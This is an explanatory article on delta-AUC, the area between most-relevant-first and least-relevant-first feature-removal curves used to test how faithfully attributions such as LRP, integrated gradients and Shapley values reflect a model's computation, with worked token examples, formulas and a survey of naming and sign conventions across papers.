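# Delta-AUC: testing attributions by removing the most and the least relevant features first

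## What is an attribution, and why test it by removing features?

Delta-AUC measures how closely an attribution, one kind of explanation of a machine-learning model's output, matches what the model computed. An attribution gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output of the model. To test these scores, researchers remove features from the input, starting with the highest-scoring, and rerun the model after every step to plot its output. They then repeat the process from the full input, starting with the lowest-scoring features. Delta-AUC is the area between the two curves (AUC is short for "area under the curve"), and a larger area counts in the attribution's favour. Papers also call it the area between perturbation curves (ABPC), the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) or ΔA^F.

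Each output of a classifier gets its own attribution, even when the photograph is the same. For example, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave a photograph of some sheep to ResNet50, a common image classifier, and the output included "cow". Their attribution for "cow" had its highest scores on the pixels of a black sheep, while their attribution for "sheep" had them on the white animals. So the network was classifying the black sheep as a cow, possibly because its training photographs contained few black sheep. Researchers usually draw the scores as colours over the picture and call the result a heatmap or a saliency map.

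For text, the scores go to words or to tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input. Suppose a classifier receives the film review "The cast is superb and the script is brilliant" and puts the probability that the review is positive at 0.9. An attribution might give 0.2 to "superb", 0.2 to "brilliant" and zero to everything else. (The numbers are invented, but they will come in useful.)

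Single pixels are rarely the best thing to score. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) note in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Many researchers therefore use square patches or superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels that often follow the shapes in the picture. Below, a "unit" is whatever a researcher removes in one piece, whether a pixel, patch, superpixel, token or word. The "model score" is the number the researcher tracks while removing units, usually the probability of the class that the model predicted for the intact input.

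### Where the scores come from

Dozens of methods produce attributions. These are the ones that matter most for what follows:

- Gradient methods take the derivative of the model score with respect to each input value, which tells how the score would respond to a tiny change there.
- Integrated gradients adds up such derivatives along a path, normally a straight line, from a reference input (an all-black image, say) to the real one, and scales each total by how far that feature moved. The attributions then sum to the difference between the model scores of the two inputs.
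- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), starts with the model score at the output and passes it back through the network. In its basic form each neuron splits its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in. A pixel can end up with a negative score, meaning evidence against the class.
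- Attention rollout works on transformers, the networks behind current language models, in which attention weights control how much information flows from one token to another. It multiplies the weights of successive layers together to estimate how much of each input token reaches the last layer.
- Leave-one-out removes a single unit, records the change in the model score, puts the unit back and moves on to the next.
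- Shapley values come from game theory. They average the change that a unit makes over all the combinations of other units that could be present with it. The number of combinations doubles with every extra unit, so in practice researchers sample them.

Two sensible methods can give the same word very different scores, both correctly calculated, because they measure different things. Suppose the model scores the film review at 0.9 as long as either "superb" or "brilliant" is present, and at 0.5 when both are removed. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of zero, because the other word keeps the model score at 0.9. The Shapley value of "superb" is 0.2, the average of its effect when "brilliant" is absent (0.4) and when "brilliant" is present (zero).

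Gradients measure something else. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) points out that a derivative shows which changes would make a picture more or less car-like, not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions. It also cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean an identical order.

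### Why there is no answer key

Disagreement on that scale can't be settled by checking each method against the correct attribution, because for an ordinary trained network nobody knows what that is. Training sets the network's weights, often many millions of them, but doesn't record which pixels matter for which output. Researchers can build artificial data sets in which they know the relevant features in advance, but these are of limited help with a network that somebody else trained on photographs.

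People also cannot provide a correct attribution to compare against by marking the pixels or words that ought to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one.

People mark the features they would have used themselves, but a network can get the right answer by other means. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects cows by the grass, and imagine another that recognises a car partly by the road under it. An attribution with high scores on the road would describe that second classifier correctly but score lower when compared with an outline of the car. Bach and colleagues found a real case in a network for handwritten digits. LRP gave high scores to blank pixels beside the strokes of a 3, in places where extra strokes would have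 made it an 8. When they inverted those pixels, the network's output for "3" fell quickly. Grading the heatmap by whether it stayed on the digit would have counted the same pixels as errors.

Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps its users do what they set out to do. Delta-AUC tests only faithfulness.

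An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. That might be tolerable in a trivia game, but when a judge is weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst kind.

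### The removal test and where it came from

The remaining option is to experiment on the model. If the ranking is right, removing the top-ranked units should lower the model score, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should leave it roughly unchanged. This test doesn't require anyone to say which units should matter. Removing units from the top of the ranking down is called most relevant first (MoRF), and removing them from the bottom up is called least relevant first (LeRF). Delta-AUC combines the model score curves from these two orders.

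The test assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. The film review violates this assumption. Removing "superb" leaves the model score at 0.9, which looks like a failure for an attribution that ranked the word joint top. Removing "brilliant" as well lowers the score to 0.5. A test that stopped after one removal would have marked a reasonable attribution wrong, which is one argument for following the whole curve, though the test still relies on the assumption.

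Bach and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2015, under the name pixel flipping. Their digit images had pixel values from −1 for white to 1 for black, so they could "remove" a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. They took 1,011 images of threes and 983 of fours and flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first. The network's output for the correct digit dropped sharply. When they began with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero, it declined only slowly. Today's pair of curves is similar, but a LeRF run now begins with the lowest scores. For LRP, those are the negative scores, which mark pixels that count against the class.

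Flipping pixels works for black-and-white digits, but a brown pixel in a photograph has no obvious opposite. Later that year, Samek and colleagues generalised the procedure into region perturbation, which replaces squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant square. They replaced 100 squares per image, 15.7% of the picture, in 5,040 images from each of three collections. They scored each method by the area over the MoRF curve, which is larger when the curve falls early. LRP scored highest on all three collections. On one of them, replacing the squares that gradient heatmaps ranked most relevant had less effect than replacing squares at random.

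In the appendix of the same paper, Samek and colleagues define the LeRF order and delta-AUC, the area between the two curves. They use this area to choose among four ways of corrupting a square. They say it reflects the quality of the heatmap, the class score and the corruption method together.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced a similar pair of tests in *RISE* in 2018. Their deletion test removes pixels from the most relevant down, and a small area under the curve is good. Their insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Insertion is mostly the LeRF curve run backwards, because restoring the top ten units gives the same image as removing all the others from the bottom up. An undated catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, treats the two as functionally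 equivalent. The equivalence requires the same filler in both directions, though, and *RISE* used a constant colour for deletion and blur for insertion.

Developers of attribution methods introduced these tests. The team behind LRP published pixel flipping, members of that team published region perturbation, and *RISE* proposed deletion and insertion along with an attribution method of the same name. Each time, the new test favoured its developers' own method. Samek and colleagues respond to the charge of bias by arguing that nothing in region perturbation depends on the conservation rule that LRP follows. That narrow point seems right, but Blücher and colleagues complain that authors still commonly use such tests to show that their latest method is superior, usually in a single set-up.

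The standard formulation for text comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven data sets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Researchers had erased words before, and Arras and colleagues had already applied LRP to documents in *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017). *ERASER* measures comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those tokens are kept. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

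*ERASER* also has the human markings, so it can be used to compare plausibility and faithfulness directly. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. On film reviews, attention matched the human markings better, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, while random scores got 0.058. Across the seven data sets, attention matched the human markings better on five, and LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven.

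These classifiers were small and not state of the art by today's standards, and LIME may have had an advantage because it perturbs inputs itself. Still, a researcher who chose the method that best matched the human markings would often have picked the less faithful one, as measured by removal.

The procedure is still in use. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) ranks features by their Shapley values and applies MoRF, LeRF and the area between them to models that outline structures in three-dimensional scans.

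### Something has to go in the gap

Most networks cannot run on an input with a piece missing. An image classifier, for example, expects a number at every pixel, so blacking out a pixel only replaces one number with another. Blücher and colleagues name some exceptions, such as models built from decision trees, and transformers, which can take in fewer patches. Otherwise the experimenter has to put a replacement where the unit was. Even in text, deleting a word can leave a sentence that reviewers would not write, such as "The cast is and the script is brilliant".

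Removed parts of an image can be replaced with black, grey, blur, random noise, a piece of another photograph, or a patch painted by an image generator, but none of these is neutral. Bach and colleagues warned in 2015 that a grey box may hide a flower well but do little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur. Blur can leave enough detail for a good classifier to infer the rest. A replacement can also add evidence that was never in the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues describe an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas, which a classifier may label a balloon with high probability.

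When a grey square covers a sheep's head and the model's score falls, part of the drop may come from the missing head and part from the grey square, but the curve shows only the total.

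## How are the two curves and delta-AUC computed?

Once the experimenter has picked a replacement, the rest of the test is routine:

1. Run the model on the intact input and record the model score. Some researchers record the logit, the raw number that the network converts into a probability, instead of the probability itself.
2. Compute an attribution for that same output. If a unit contains several features, add up their scores.
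3. Rank the units from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Swap the top-ranked unit for its replacement, or the top-ranked batch if there are too many units to do one by one. Run the model again and record the score.
5. Do the same to the next unit or batch, leave the earlier replacements in place, and carry on until nothing of the original input is left. The recorded scores form the MoRF curve.
6. Go back to the intact input and repeat steps 4 and 5 from the bottom of the ranking up. This gives the LeRF curve.
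7. Work out the area under each curve and subtract the MoRF area from the LeRF area.
8. Repeat for every input in the test set and average the results.

Unlike in leave-one-out, each feature stays replaced as more are replaced. Both curves therefore start at the score of the intact input and end at the score of the input with every feature replaced, and they can differ only in between. An image cut into 196 patches needs 392 runs of the model, with 195 partly replaced images for each order plus the two shared endpoints.

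For the formulas, let $f$ be the model score and $x_k$ the input after $k$ of $K$ replacement steps, so that $x_0$ is intact and $x_K$ is fully removed. Let $t_k$ be the fraction of units replaced by step $k$, which runs from 0 to 1. The trapezoid rule joins the recorded points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them:

$$A_{\text{MoRF}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (t_k - t_{k-1})\,\frac{f(x^{\text{MoRF}}_{k-1}) + f(x^{\text{MoRF}}_{k})}{2}$$

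$$A_{\text{LeRF}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (t_k - t_{k-1})\,\frac{f(x^{\text{LeRF}}_{k-1}) + f(x^{\text{LeRF}}_{k})}{2}$$

$$\Delta\text{AUC} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$$

When all the steps are the same size, each area is the sum of the recorded scores, with the first and last halved, divided by $K$. The curves have the same first and last scores, which cancel in the subtraction, so delta-AUC is the sum of the differences between the curves at the intermediate steps, divided by $K$.

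### Four tokens, worked through

Suppose a model's score is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Token A contributes +4, B +3, C +1 and D −2, so the intact input scores 6 and the input with all tokens removed scores 0. Leave-one-out and Shapley values both equal these contributions, so the right attribution is not in dispute.

| Tokens replaced so far | Latest in MoRF order | Model score | Latest in LeRF order | Model score |
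|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 | none | 6 |
| 1 | A (+4) | 2 | D (−2) | 8 |
| 2 | B (+3) | −1 | C (+1) | 7 |
| 3 | C (+1) | −2 | B (+3) | 4 |
| 4 | D (−2) | 0 | A (+4) | 0 |

The MoRF area is (3 + 2 − 1 − 2 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the LeRF area is (3 + 8 + 7 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 5.5. Delta-AUC is therefore 5.5 − 0.5 = 5.0, the maximum for any ranking of these four tokens. Reversing the ranking swaps the curves and gives −5.0, and random rankings average zero.

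The LeRF curve rises before it falls. This is correct because D lowers the output, so removing D raises it. For the same reason, the MoRF curve falls below its endpoint, then rises back to it when D is removed last.

### Signed and absolute rankings

The example ranks tokens by their signed scores, which puts D last. Some researchers rank by absolute value instead, so that the ranking reflects how much a unit matters in either direction. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which traces the reasoning of vision-language models back to input tokens, ranks them this way.

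Sorting by absolute value gives the order A, B, D, C. The MoRF scores become 6, 2, −1, 1, 0, with an area of 1.25, and the LeRF scores become 6, 5, 7, 4, 0, with an area of 4.75. Delta-AUC falls to 3.5, although the model and the attribution are unchanged. Comparing one method sorted by signed scores with another sorted by absolute scores is therefore partly a comparison of sort orders. Mixing the two orders within a single result is no better, because a signed LeRF area minus an absolute MoRF area gives 4.25, which is not the delta-AUC of either ranking.

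On real networks, the absolute ranking sometimes scores higher than the signed ranking. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, measured the area between the curves for a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of food, averaging over 5,000 test images. For integrated gradients, the absolute ranking scored 22.6 and the signed ranking 11.6. They then trained the network on images with randomly blacked-out pixels, so that black pixels would not be unusual at test time. After this training, the signed ranking scored 67.7 and the absolute ranking 29.4.

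Brocki and Chung explain that the signed ranking depends on the LeRF curve rising when counter-evidence is removed, as it does with token D. In the ordinary network the curve fell from the start. They suspect that the black pixels disturbed the model enough to hide the rise, and the curve did rise in the retrained network. So which of the two rankings scores better can change even when the method for computing attributions stays the same.

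*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from language, computes a signed and an absolute average for each word. The signed average shows whether the word supports or opposes a dementia prediction, and the absolute average shows how large its contribution is regardless of direction. A faithfulness test can use either signed or absolute scores, provided it uses the same kind for every method it compares. Attention rollout has no negative scores, so it cannot mark a token as counter-evidence. A fair comparison that includes it would report the signed methods with both signed and absolute scores.

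Models with a single output may need a sign correction. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts from recordings of brain activity whether a person moved, or imagined moving, the left or the right fist. The network has one logit, whose sign determines the decision. When the decision is negative, removing the evidence for it raises the logit. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used only the MoRF curve, and without a correction, positive and negative decisions would have cancelled out in the average. They therefore multiplied both the relevance scores and the area under the curve by the sign of the original output.

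Delta-AUC is only slightly more robust than a MoRF curve here. If we flip every sign in the four-token example, the intact input scores −6. A signed ranking still gets a delta-AUC of 5.0 if the curves track the logit that the attribution explains, but it gets −5.0 if the experimenter tracks confidence in the negative decision and forgets to flip the ranking. An absolute ranking gets −3.5 with the uncorrected logit, so the correction is necessary in that case.

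### Settings that change the number

The experimenter first chooses the size of the units, which limits what the ranking can express. In the example, suppose A and D are neighbouring pieces of one word and the experimenter removes them together. One is strong evidence and the other strong counter-evidence, so they partly cancel and the joint unit contributes only +2. The ranking becomes B, A with D, C, and delta-AUC drops from 5.0 to 1.33. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* divides body scans either into whole organs, with about nine units per region, or into several hundred small blocks of equal size. The equal blocks often got the best scores in the removal test, but the organs made explanations that were easier to interpret clinically.

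Delta-AUC also depends on the step size. Replacing the four tokens two at a time leaves one intermediate point per curve, −1 for MoRF and 7 for LeRF, and delta-AUC becomes 4.0. Replacing all four at once gives zero for any attribution. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) recommends an area between curves partly because it is "invariant to the step-size". This is true in the sense that doubling the number of steps does not double the area, but a coarse grid still misses how the curves change between its points.

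Many image experiments use a coarse grid to limit computation. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) removes or inserts 10% of the pixels at a time and averages over 10,000 images. Even with steps this large, a full pair of curves takes 20 model runs per image, or 200,000 in all.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, estimate the area by averaging the scores at randomly chosen steps. This estimate is unbiased, and they prove a bound on its error. For a score between 0 and 1, the bound implies that 1,000 random steps give an estimate within 0.05 of the exact area at least 98% of the time. Removing the pixels of a modest photograph one at a time would take about 50,000 steps. They wanted the estimate so that they could train a network to maximise the area directly.

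Standard delta-AUC ranks the units once, on the intact input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also uses 10% steps, but after each step it computes a new attribution for the partly masked text and uses that to choose the next tokens. The resulting curve therefore evaluates a series of attributions.

The experimenter also has to choose which score to track, and it should be the score for the originally predicted class throughout. If the model switches from "cow" to "dog" halfway through and the experimenter starts recording the probability of "dog", the curve can rise just when the evidence for "cow" has been removed.

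Even for one class, delta-AUC depends on whether the curves use probabilities or logits. If we treat the scores in the example as logits and convert them to probabilities with the logistic function, delta-AUC becomes 0.43 on a scale that cannot exceed 1. Removing D, which raised the logit from 6 to 8, raises the probability only from 0.998 to 0.9997. The LeRF areas for the signed and absolute rankings, 5.5 and 4.75 on logits, are both about 0.93 on probabilities, so the LeRF curve loses almost all its information about counter-evidence.

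Generated text can be scored in more ways. *Tracing the Evidence* keeps the original text fixed and tracks its length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would score 0.42. The normalisation puts long and short answers on the same scale.

In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 3.1-8B write a new answer at each step. They gave it 350 questions, each with a passage to answer from, and removed tokens from the passage by blocking all attention to them. They computed delta-AUC with five model scores. These include perplexity, which is low when the model gives a text high probability, and ROUGE-L and BLEU, which measure how many words and phrases the new answer shares with the original one. AttnLRP is a version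 of LRP for transformers, MACS is Lan and colleagues' own method, and AtMan tests tokens by altering the attention they receive.

| Model score | AttnLRP | MACS | Attention rollout | AtMan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Perplexity | −0.126 | −0.118 | −0.039 | −0.021 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| BLEU | 0.344 | 0.332 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.210 | 0.205 | 0.051 | 0.036 |

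The order of the methods is the same in every row, although the gap between AttnLRP and MACS is always within the margin of error. Delta-AUC varies almost fourfold for the same attributions of the same model, so a value of 0.3 in one paper and 0.1 in another may differ only because the papers chose different scores.

Lan and colleagues also stop early. They measure with 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the tokens removed and divide the area by 0.2, so the result is still an average. Stopping early requires fewer model runs and avoids passages with most of their tokens missing. But the MoRF curve then tests only the top fifth of the ranking and the LeRF curve only the bottom fifth, so randomly shuffling the middle 60% would not change the score. The curves also no longer meet at the end. In the four-token example, stopping after one token gives an average of 4 for MoRF and 7 for LeRF, so the delta-AUC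 is 3.0.

### Normalisation, monotone curves and ties

Raw areas depend on the model's score for the intact input, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* warns against comparing them between models, even between two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model for classifying text. Lan and colleagues divide each curve by its starting value. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations* rescales each curve so that the intact input scores 1 and the fully removed input scores 0. In the example, both methods give 5.0 / 6 = 0.83.

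They agree because the fully removed input happens to score 0. In general, subtracting a constant from both curves doesn't change the gap between them, so only the divisor matters. If the intact input scores 0.52 and the fully removed input 0.50, rescaling between the ends divides by just 0.02. An average gap of 0.1 then becomes a normalised delta-AUC of 5, and that one input can dominate the average over a test set. If the fully removed input scores higher than the intact one, the divisor is negative and rescaling reverses the sign of the result.

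*Tracing the Evidence* also forces each curve to move in one direction by taking, at every step, the lowest value so far for deletion and the highest so far for insertion. This tidies up noisy curves, but it can only lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area, so any difference between them can only grow. Applied to the four tokens, it would raise delta-AUC from 5.0 to 5.5, and random rankings would no longer average zero.

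Tie-breaking matters little for most attributions, but it can distort delta-AUC when many tokens have the same score. Møller and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule. Suppose an attribution gives all four tokens a score of zero, and the software breaks ties from left to right. If the tokens are in the order A, B, C, D, the MoRF run removes them in the best possible order. Reversing that order for LeRF then gives the attribution a perfect delta-AUC of 5.0, even though it contains no information. Sorting again for LeRF with the same left-to-right rule instead makes both curves identical, so delta-AUC is zero. Attributions with long stretches of zeros, such as the film review's, can have a milder form of this problem. Breaking ties at random, reversing the order exactly and averaging over several repeats avoids it.

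Random replacements also need to be repeated, because a single one gives a noisier curve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which formally restates the 2015 region-perturbation test, defines the score at each step as an average over random fillings of the same squares.

### Insertion minus deletion

When a paper uses the insertion and deletion tests from *RISE*, delta-AUC can often be computed by subtracting the area under one curve from the area under the other. The deletion curve is the MoRF curve. If both tests use the same replacement and the model is deterministic, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve in reverse order. For the four tokens, the insertion curve is 0, 4, 7, 8, 6.

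The insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backwards, so the areas under the two are equal. Insertion area minus deletion area therefore equals delta-AUC: 5.5 − 0.5 = 5.0.

Møller and colleagues prove a version of this identity, but their formula uses an unusual deletion curve, which removes the least relevant features first and plots the change in the output. Under a shared replacement, the insertion area is therefore 1 minus the deletion area. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area would give 1 less than twice the insertion area, which isn't delta-AUC.

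The identity doesn't hold when insertion and deletion use different replacements, as in the *RISE* convention that Møller and colleagues follow in their experiments. The insertion curve is then the LeRF curve for blur and the deletion curve is the MoRF curve for blackout, so the two don't share an endpoint.

The four-token example shows how far off this can be. Suppose a second, gentler replacement leaves half of each token's contribution in place, as a blur might do to a patch of a photograph. Using it for both curves gives a delta-AUC of 2.5, while using full removal for both gives 5.0. Using the gentler replacement for insertion and full removal for deletion gives 5.75 − 0.5 = 5.25, which is higher than using either one for both curves.

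The problem is clearer with random rankings. Their average insertion area is 4.5, because the gentle curve runs from 3 up to 6, and their average deletion area is 3. The difference is 1.5 rather than zero, even though the rankings contain no information. A paper that reports insertion minus deletion with two replacements should therefore also report the difference for a random ordering as a baseline.

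### Names and signs

Samek and colleagues defined the area between the curves in 2015, and later papers use different names for it. *DLBacktrace* (2024), which presents an attribution method for several kinds of network, calls it "Delta AUC". Lan and colleagues call it "symmetric relevance gain", a name they take from Blücher and colleagues. They also write MIF and LIF, for most and least influential (or important) first, as do Brocki and Chung, where others write MoRF and LeRF. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) use ΔA^F for the area on the predicted class's logit.

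| Name | Where | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Delta AUC | *DLBacktrace* | Text, with an unknown-word token as the replacement |
| SRG | Lan and colleagues | Stops at 20% of tokens and divides by the starting score |
| ΔA^F | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Uses raw logits, so values can exceed 1 |
| A | Brocki and Chung | Depends on whether the ranking is signed or absolute |
| ABPC | *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations* | Divides the summed gaps by the number of steps |
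| ABPC | *DocXEval* | Divides by the number of steps plus one |

The last entry, *DocXEval* (2026), evaluates explanations for models that read documents. Its formula gives 4.0 for the four tokens, while the formula in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations* gives 5.0. The two results differ by 1% with a hundred steps and by 9% with ten.

The older area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which uses only the MoRF order, varies in the same way. For the four tokens, dividing by the number of steps plus one gives 5.0, dividing by the number of steps gives 6.25, and the trapezoid rule gives 5.5. "Area over" means the area between the curve and the starting score, but some papers report an "insertion AOPC" that is actually the area under the insertion curve.

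Sign errors are worse than errors in the divisor. The curves so far plot the model's output, but some papers plot the change in the output, so a good ranking gives a high MoRF curve and a low LeRF curve. In the four-token example, the areas swap to 5.5 for MoRF and 0.5 for LeRF, and the usual subtraction, LeRF minus MoRF, gives −5.0 instead of 5.0.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use both conventions in one appendix. They first compare attribution methods on models that identify cell types from gene activity, using LeRF minus MoRF. On one of these models, LRP scores 5.14, attention rollout 0.885, a random ranking −0.008 and integrated gradients −1.576. The score for integrated gradients is a real failure, because the logit was on average higher along the MoRF curve than along the LeRF curve. For a second model, which predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered, they plot the shift in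 the prediction. The MoRF area is larger here, and the reported difference of 0.491 is MoRF minus LeRF.

Perplexity rises as a model's output gets worse, so the most negative value in Lan and colleagues' perplexity row is the best. *Behind the [MASK]* makes faithful results positive for deletion by reporting the original probability minus the masked one.

Papers don't always describe accurately what their curves plot. *DLBacktrace* describes its MoRF area as the decrease in the model's confidence, which should be large for a good attribution, but it marks lower values as better, so the area must be under the confidence itself. *DocXEval* has a sufficiency test that restores features from the most relevant down and treats a lower area under the curve as better. This makes sense only if the curve plots how far the output still falls short of the original.

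When the convention is unclear, you can usually work it out by comparing the methods with the random ordering. If the best methods have smaller MoRF areas than random, the plotted score falls as evidence is removed, and delta-AUC should be LeRF minus MoRF.

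## What does the area between the curves measure?

A model is additive if each unit adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever other units are present. The four tokens in the worked example behave this way. For an additive model, delta-AUC has a short formula and the second curve is unnecessary.

Let $c_j$ be what the $j$-th unit in the MoRF order contributes, compared with its replacement, and let $f_0$ be the score of the fully removed input. In the MoRF run, the unit is present at the start and for the next $j-1$ steps. The trapezoid rule counts the starting point as a half and each later point as a whole, so the unit adds $(j-\tfrac12)c_j/n$ to the area. In the LeRF run it stays until step $n-j$ and adds $(n-j+\tfrac12)c_j/n$. Summing over all $n$ units gives

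$$A_{\text{MoRF}} = f_0 + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(j-\tfrac12\right)c_j, \qquad A_{\text{LeRF}} = f_0 + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(n-j+\tfrac12\right)c_j$$

$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(n+1-2j)\,c_j$$

With four units, the weights are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The tokens contribute 4, 3, 1 and −2, so delta-AUC is (12 + 3 − 1 + 6) / 4 = 5.0, as before.

The formula shows what a ranking mistake costs. Swapping two neighbours in the correct order lowers delta-AUC by $2/n$ times the difference between their contributions. Swapping A and B, which contribute 4 and 3, costs 0.5, while swapping C and D costs 1.5. Mistakes over longer distances cost proportionally more, and swapping A with D takes the score from 5.0 to −4.0. The weights also sum to zero, so if all the units contribute equally, every ranking scores zero, including a correct one. (This is one reason why delta-AUC is hard to compare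 across inputs and models.)

When units don't interact, the areas under the two curves add up to $f(x) + f_0$, the score of the intact input plus the score of the fully removed one. In the four-token example, 0.5 + 5.5 = 6 + 0. The ranking doesn't affect this total, so either area determines the other, and delta-AUC equals $f(x) + f_0 - 2A_{\text{MoRF}}$. The LeRF curve is the MoRF curve rotated by 180 degrees, so it adds no information, and attribution methods rank in the same order on MoRF, LeRF and delta-AUC.

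Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) reach the same result in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* for models that predict a quantity, such as a house price. They draw a straight line between the curves' shared endpoints. The insertion area is the area below the LeRF curve and above the line, and the deletion area is the area above the MoRF curve and below the line. They show that the two areas are equal for an additive model. In the four-token example, both are 2.5. Their sum is delta-AUC, apart from a factor of $n$ that comes from measuring the horizontal axis in units instead of fractions.

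### What the second curve adds

Real models are rarely additive. Even a model that is additive in its logits stops being additive when it converts them into probabilities. Hama and colleagues show that this conversion alone creates interactions among any number of inputs, although the best ranking of the inputs stays the same.

In a simple example of an interaction, the input has four tokens, only tokens 1 and 2 matter, and the model's score is either 1 or 0. The model may need both tokens to score 1, as a classifier of food writing might need both "hot" and "dog", or either token may be enough, as with "superb" and "brilliant" in the film review. In each case, we can compare the correct ranking with a wrong one that puts the irrelevant token 3 ahead of token 2.

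| Model | Ranking | MoRF scores | MoRF area | LeRF scores | LeRF area | Delta-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Both needed (AND) | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Either suffices (OR) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Either suffices (OR) | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

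If the model needs both tokens, removing token 1 takes the score to zero, so the rest of the MoRF curve is the same wherever token 2 is ranked. A mistake in token 2's rank then affects only the LeRF curve. If either token is enough, token 1 keeps the score at 1 until the last step of the LeRF run, so the mistake affects only the MoRF curve. Delta-AUC uses both curves, so it reflects the mistake in both cases, and the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which kind of model it is.

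It falls by the same amount in both cases, and this isn't a coincidence. Hama and colleagues split the score into parts, one for each group of units. Let $m_u$ be the part that appears only when every unit in group $u$ is present. (It is negative when the units duplicate each other. In the OR model each token is worth 1 alone and the pair has a part of −1.) If first($u$) and last($u$) are the positions in the ranking of the group's highest and lowest members, their result gives

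$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \frac1n\sum_{u}\bigl(n+1-\text{first}(u)-\text{last}(u)\bigr)\,m_u$$

For a single unit, first and last are the same position, so the additive formula applies. For a pair, the weight is the same as if each member had half of the joint part, which is how Shapley values divide it. So if no interaction involves more than two units, delta-AUC is the additive formula with Shapley values in place of the contributions. Tokens 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models, which is why the AND and OR rows end in the same numbers.

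It follows that ranking by Shapley value gives the highest possible delta-AUC for these models. It doesn't always give the best result on a single curve. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three units worth 3, 2 and 1 alone, where the first two overlap. If the overlap is 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. But the area under the insertion curve is larger for the order 1, 3, 2 than for the Shapley order, 1, 2, 3, because unit 2 adds little right after unit 1. Including the MoRF curve reverses the result, with a delta-AUC of 0.83 for the Shapley order and 0.67 for the other.

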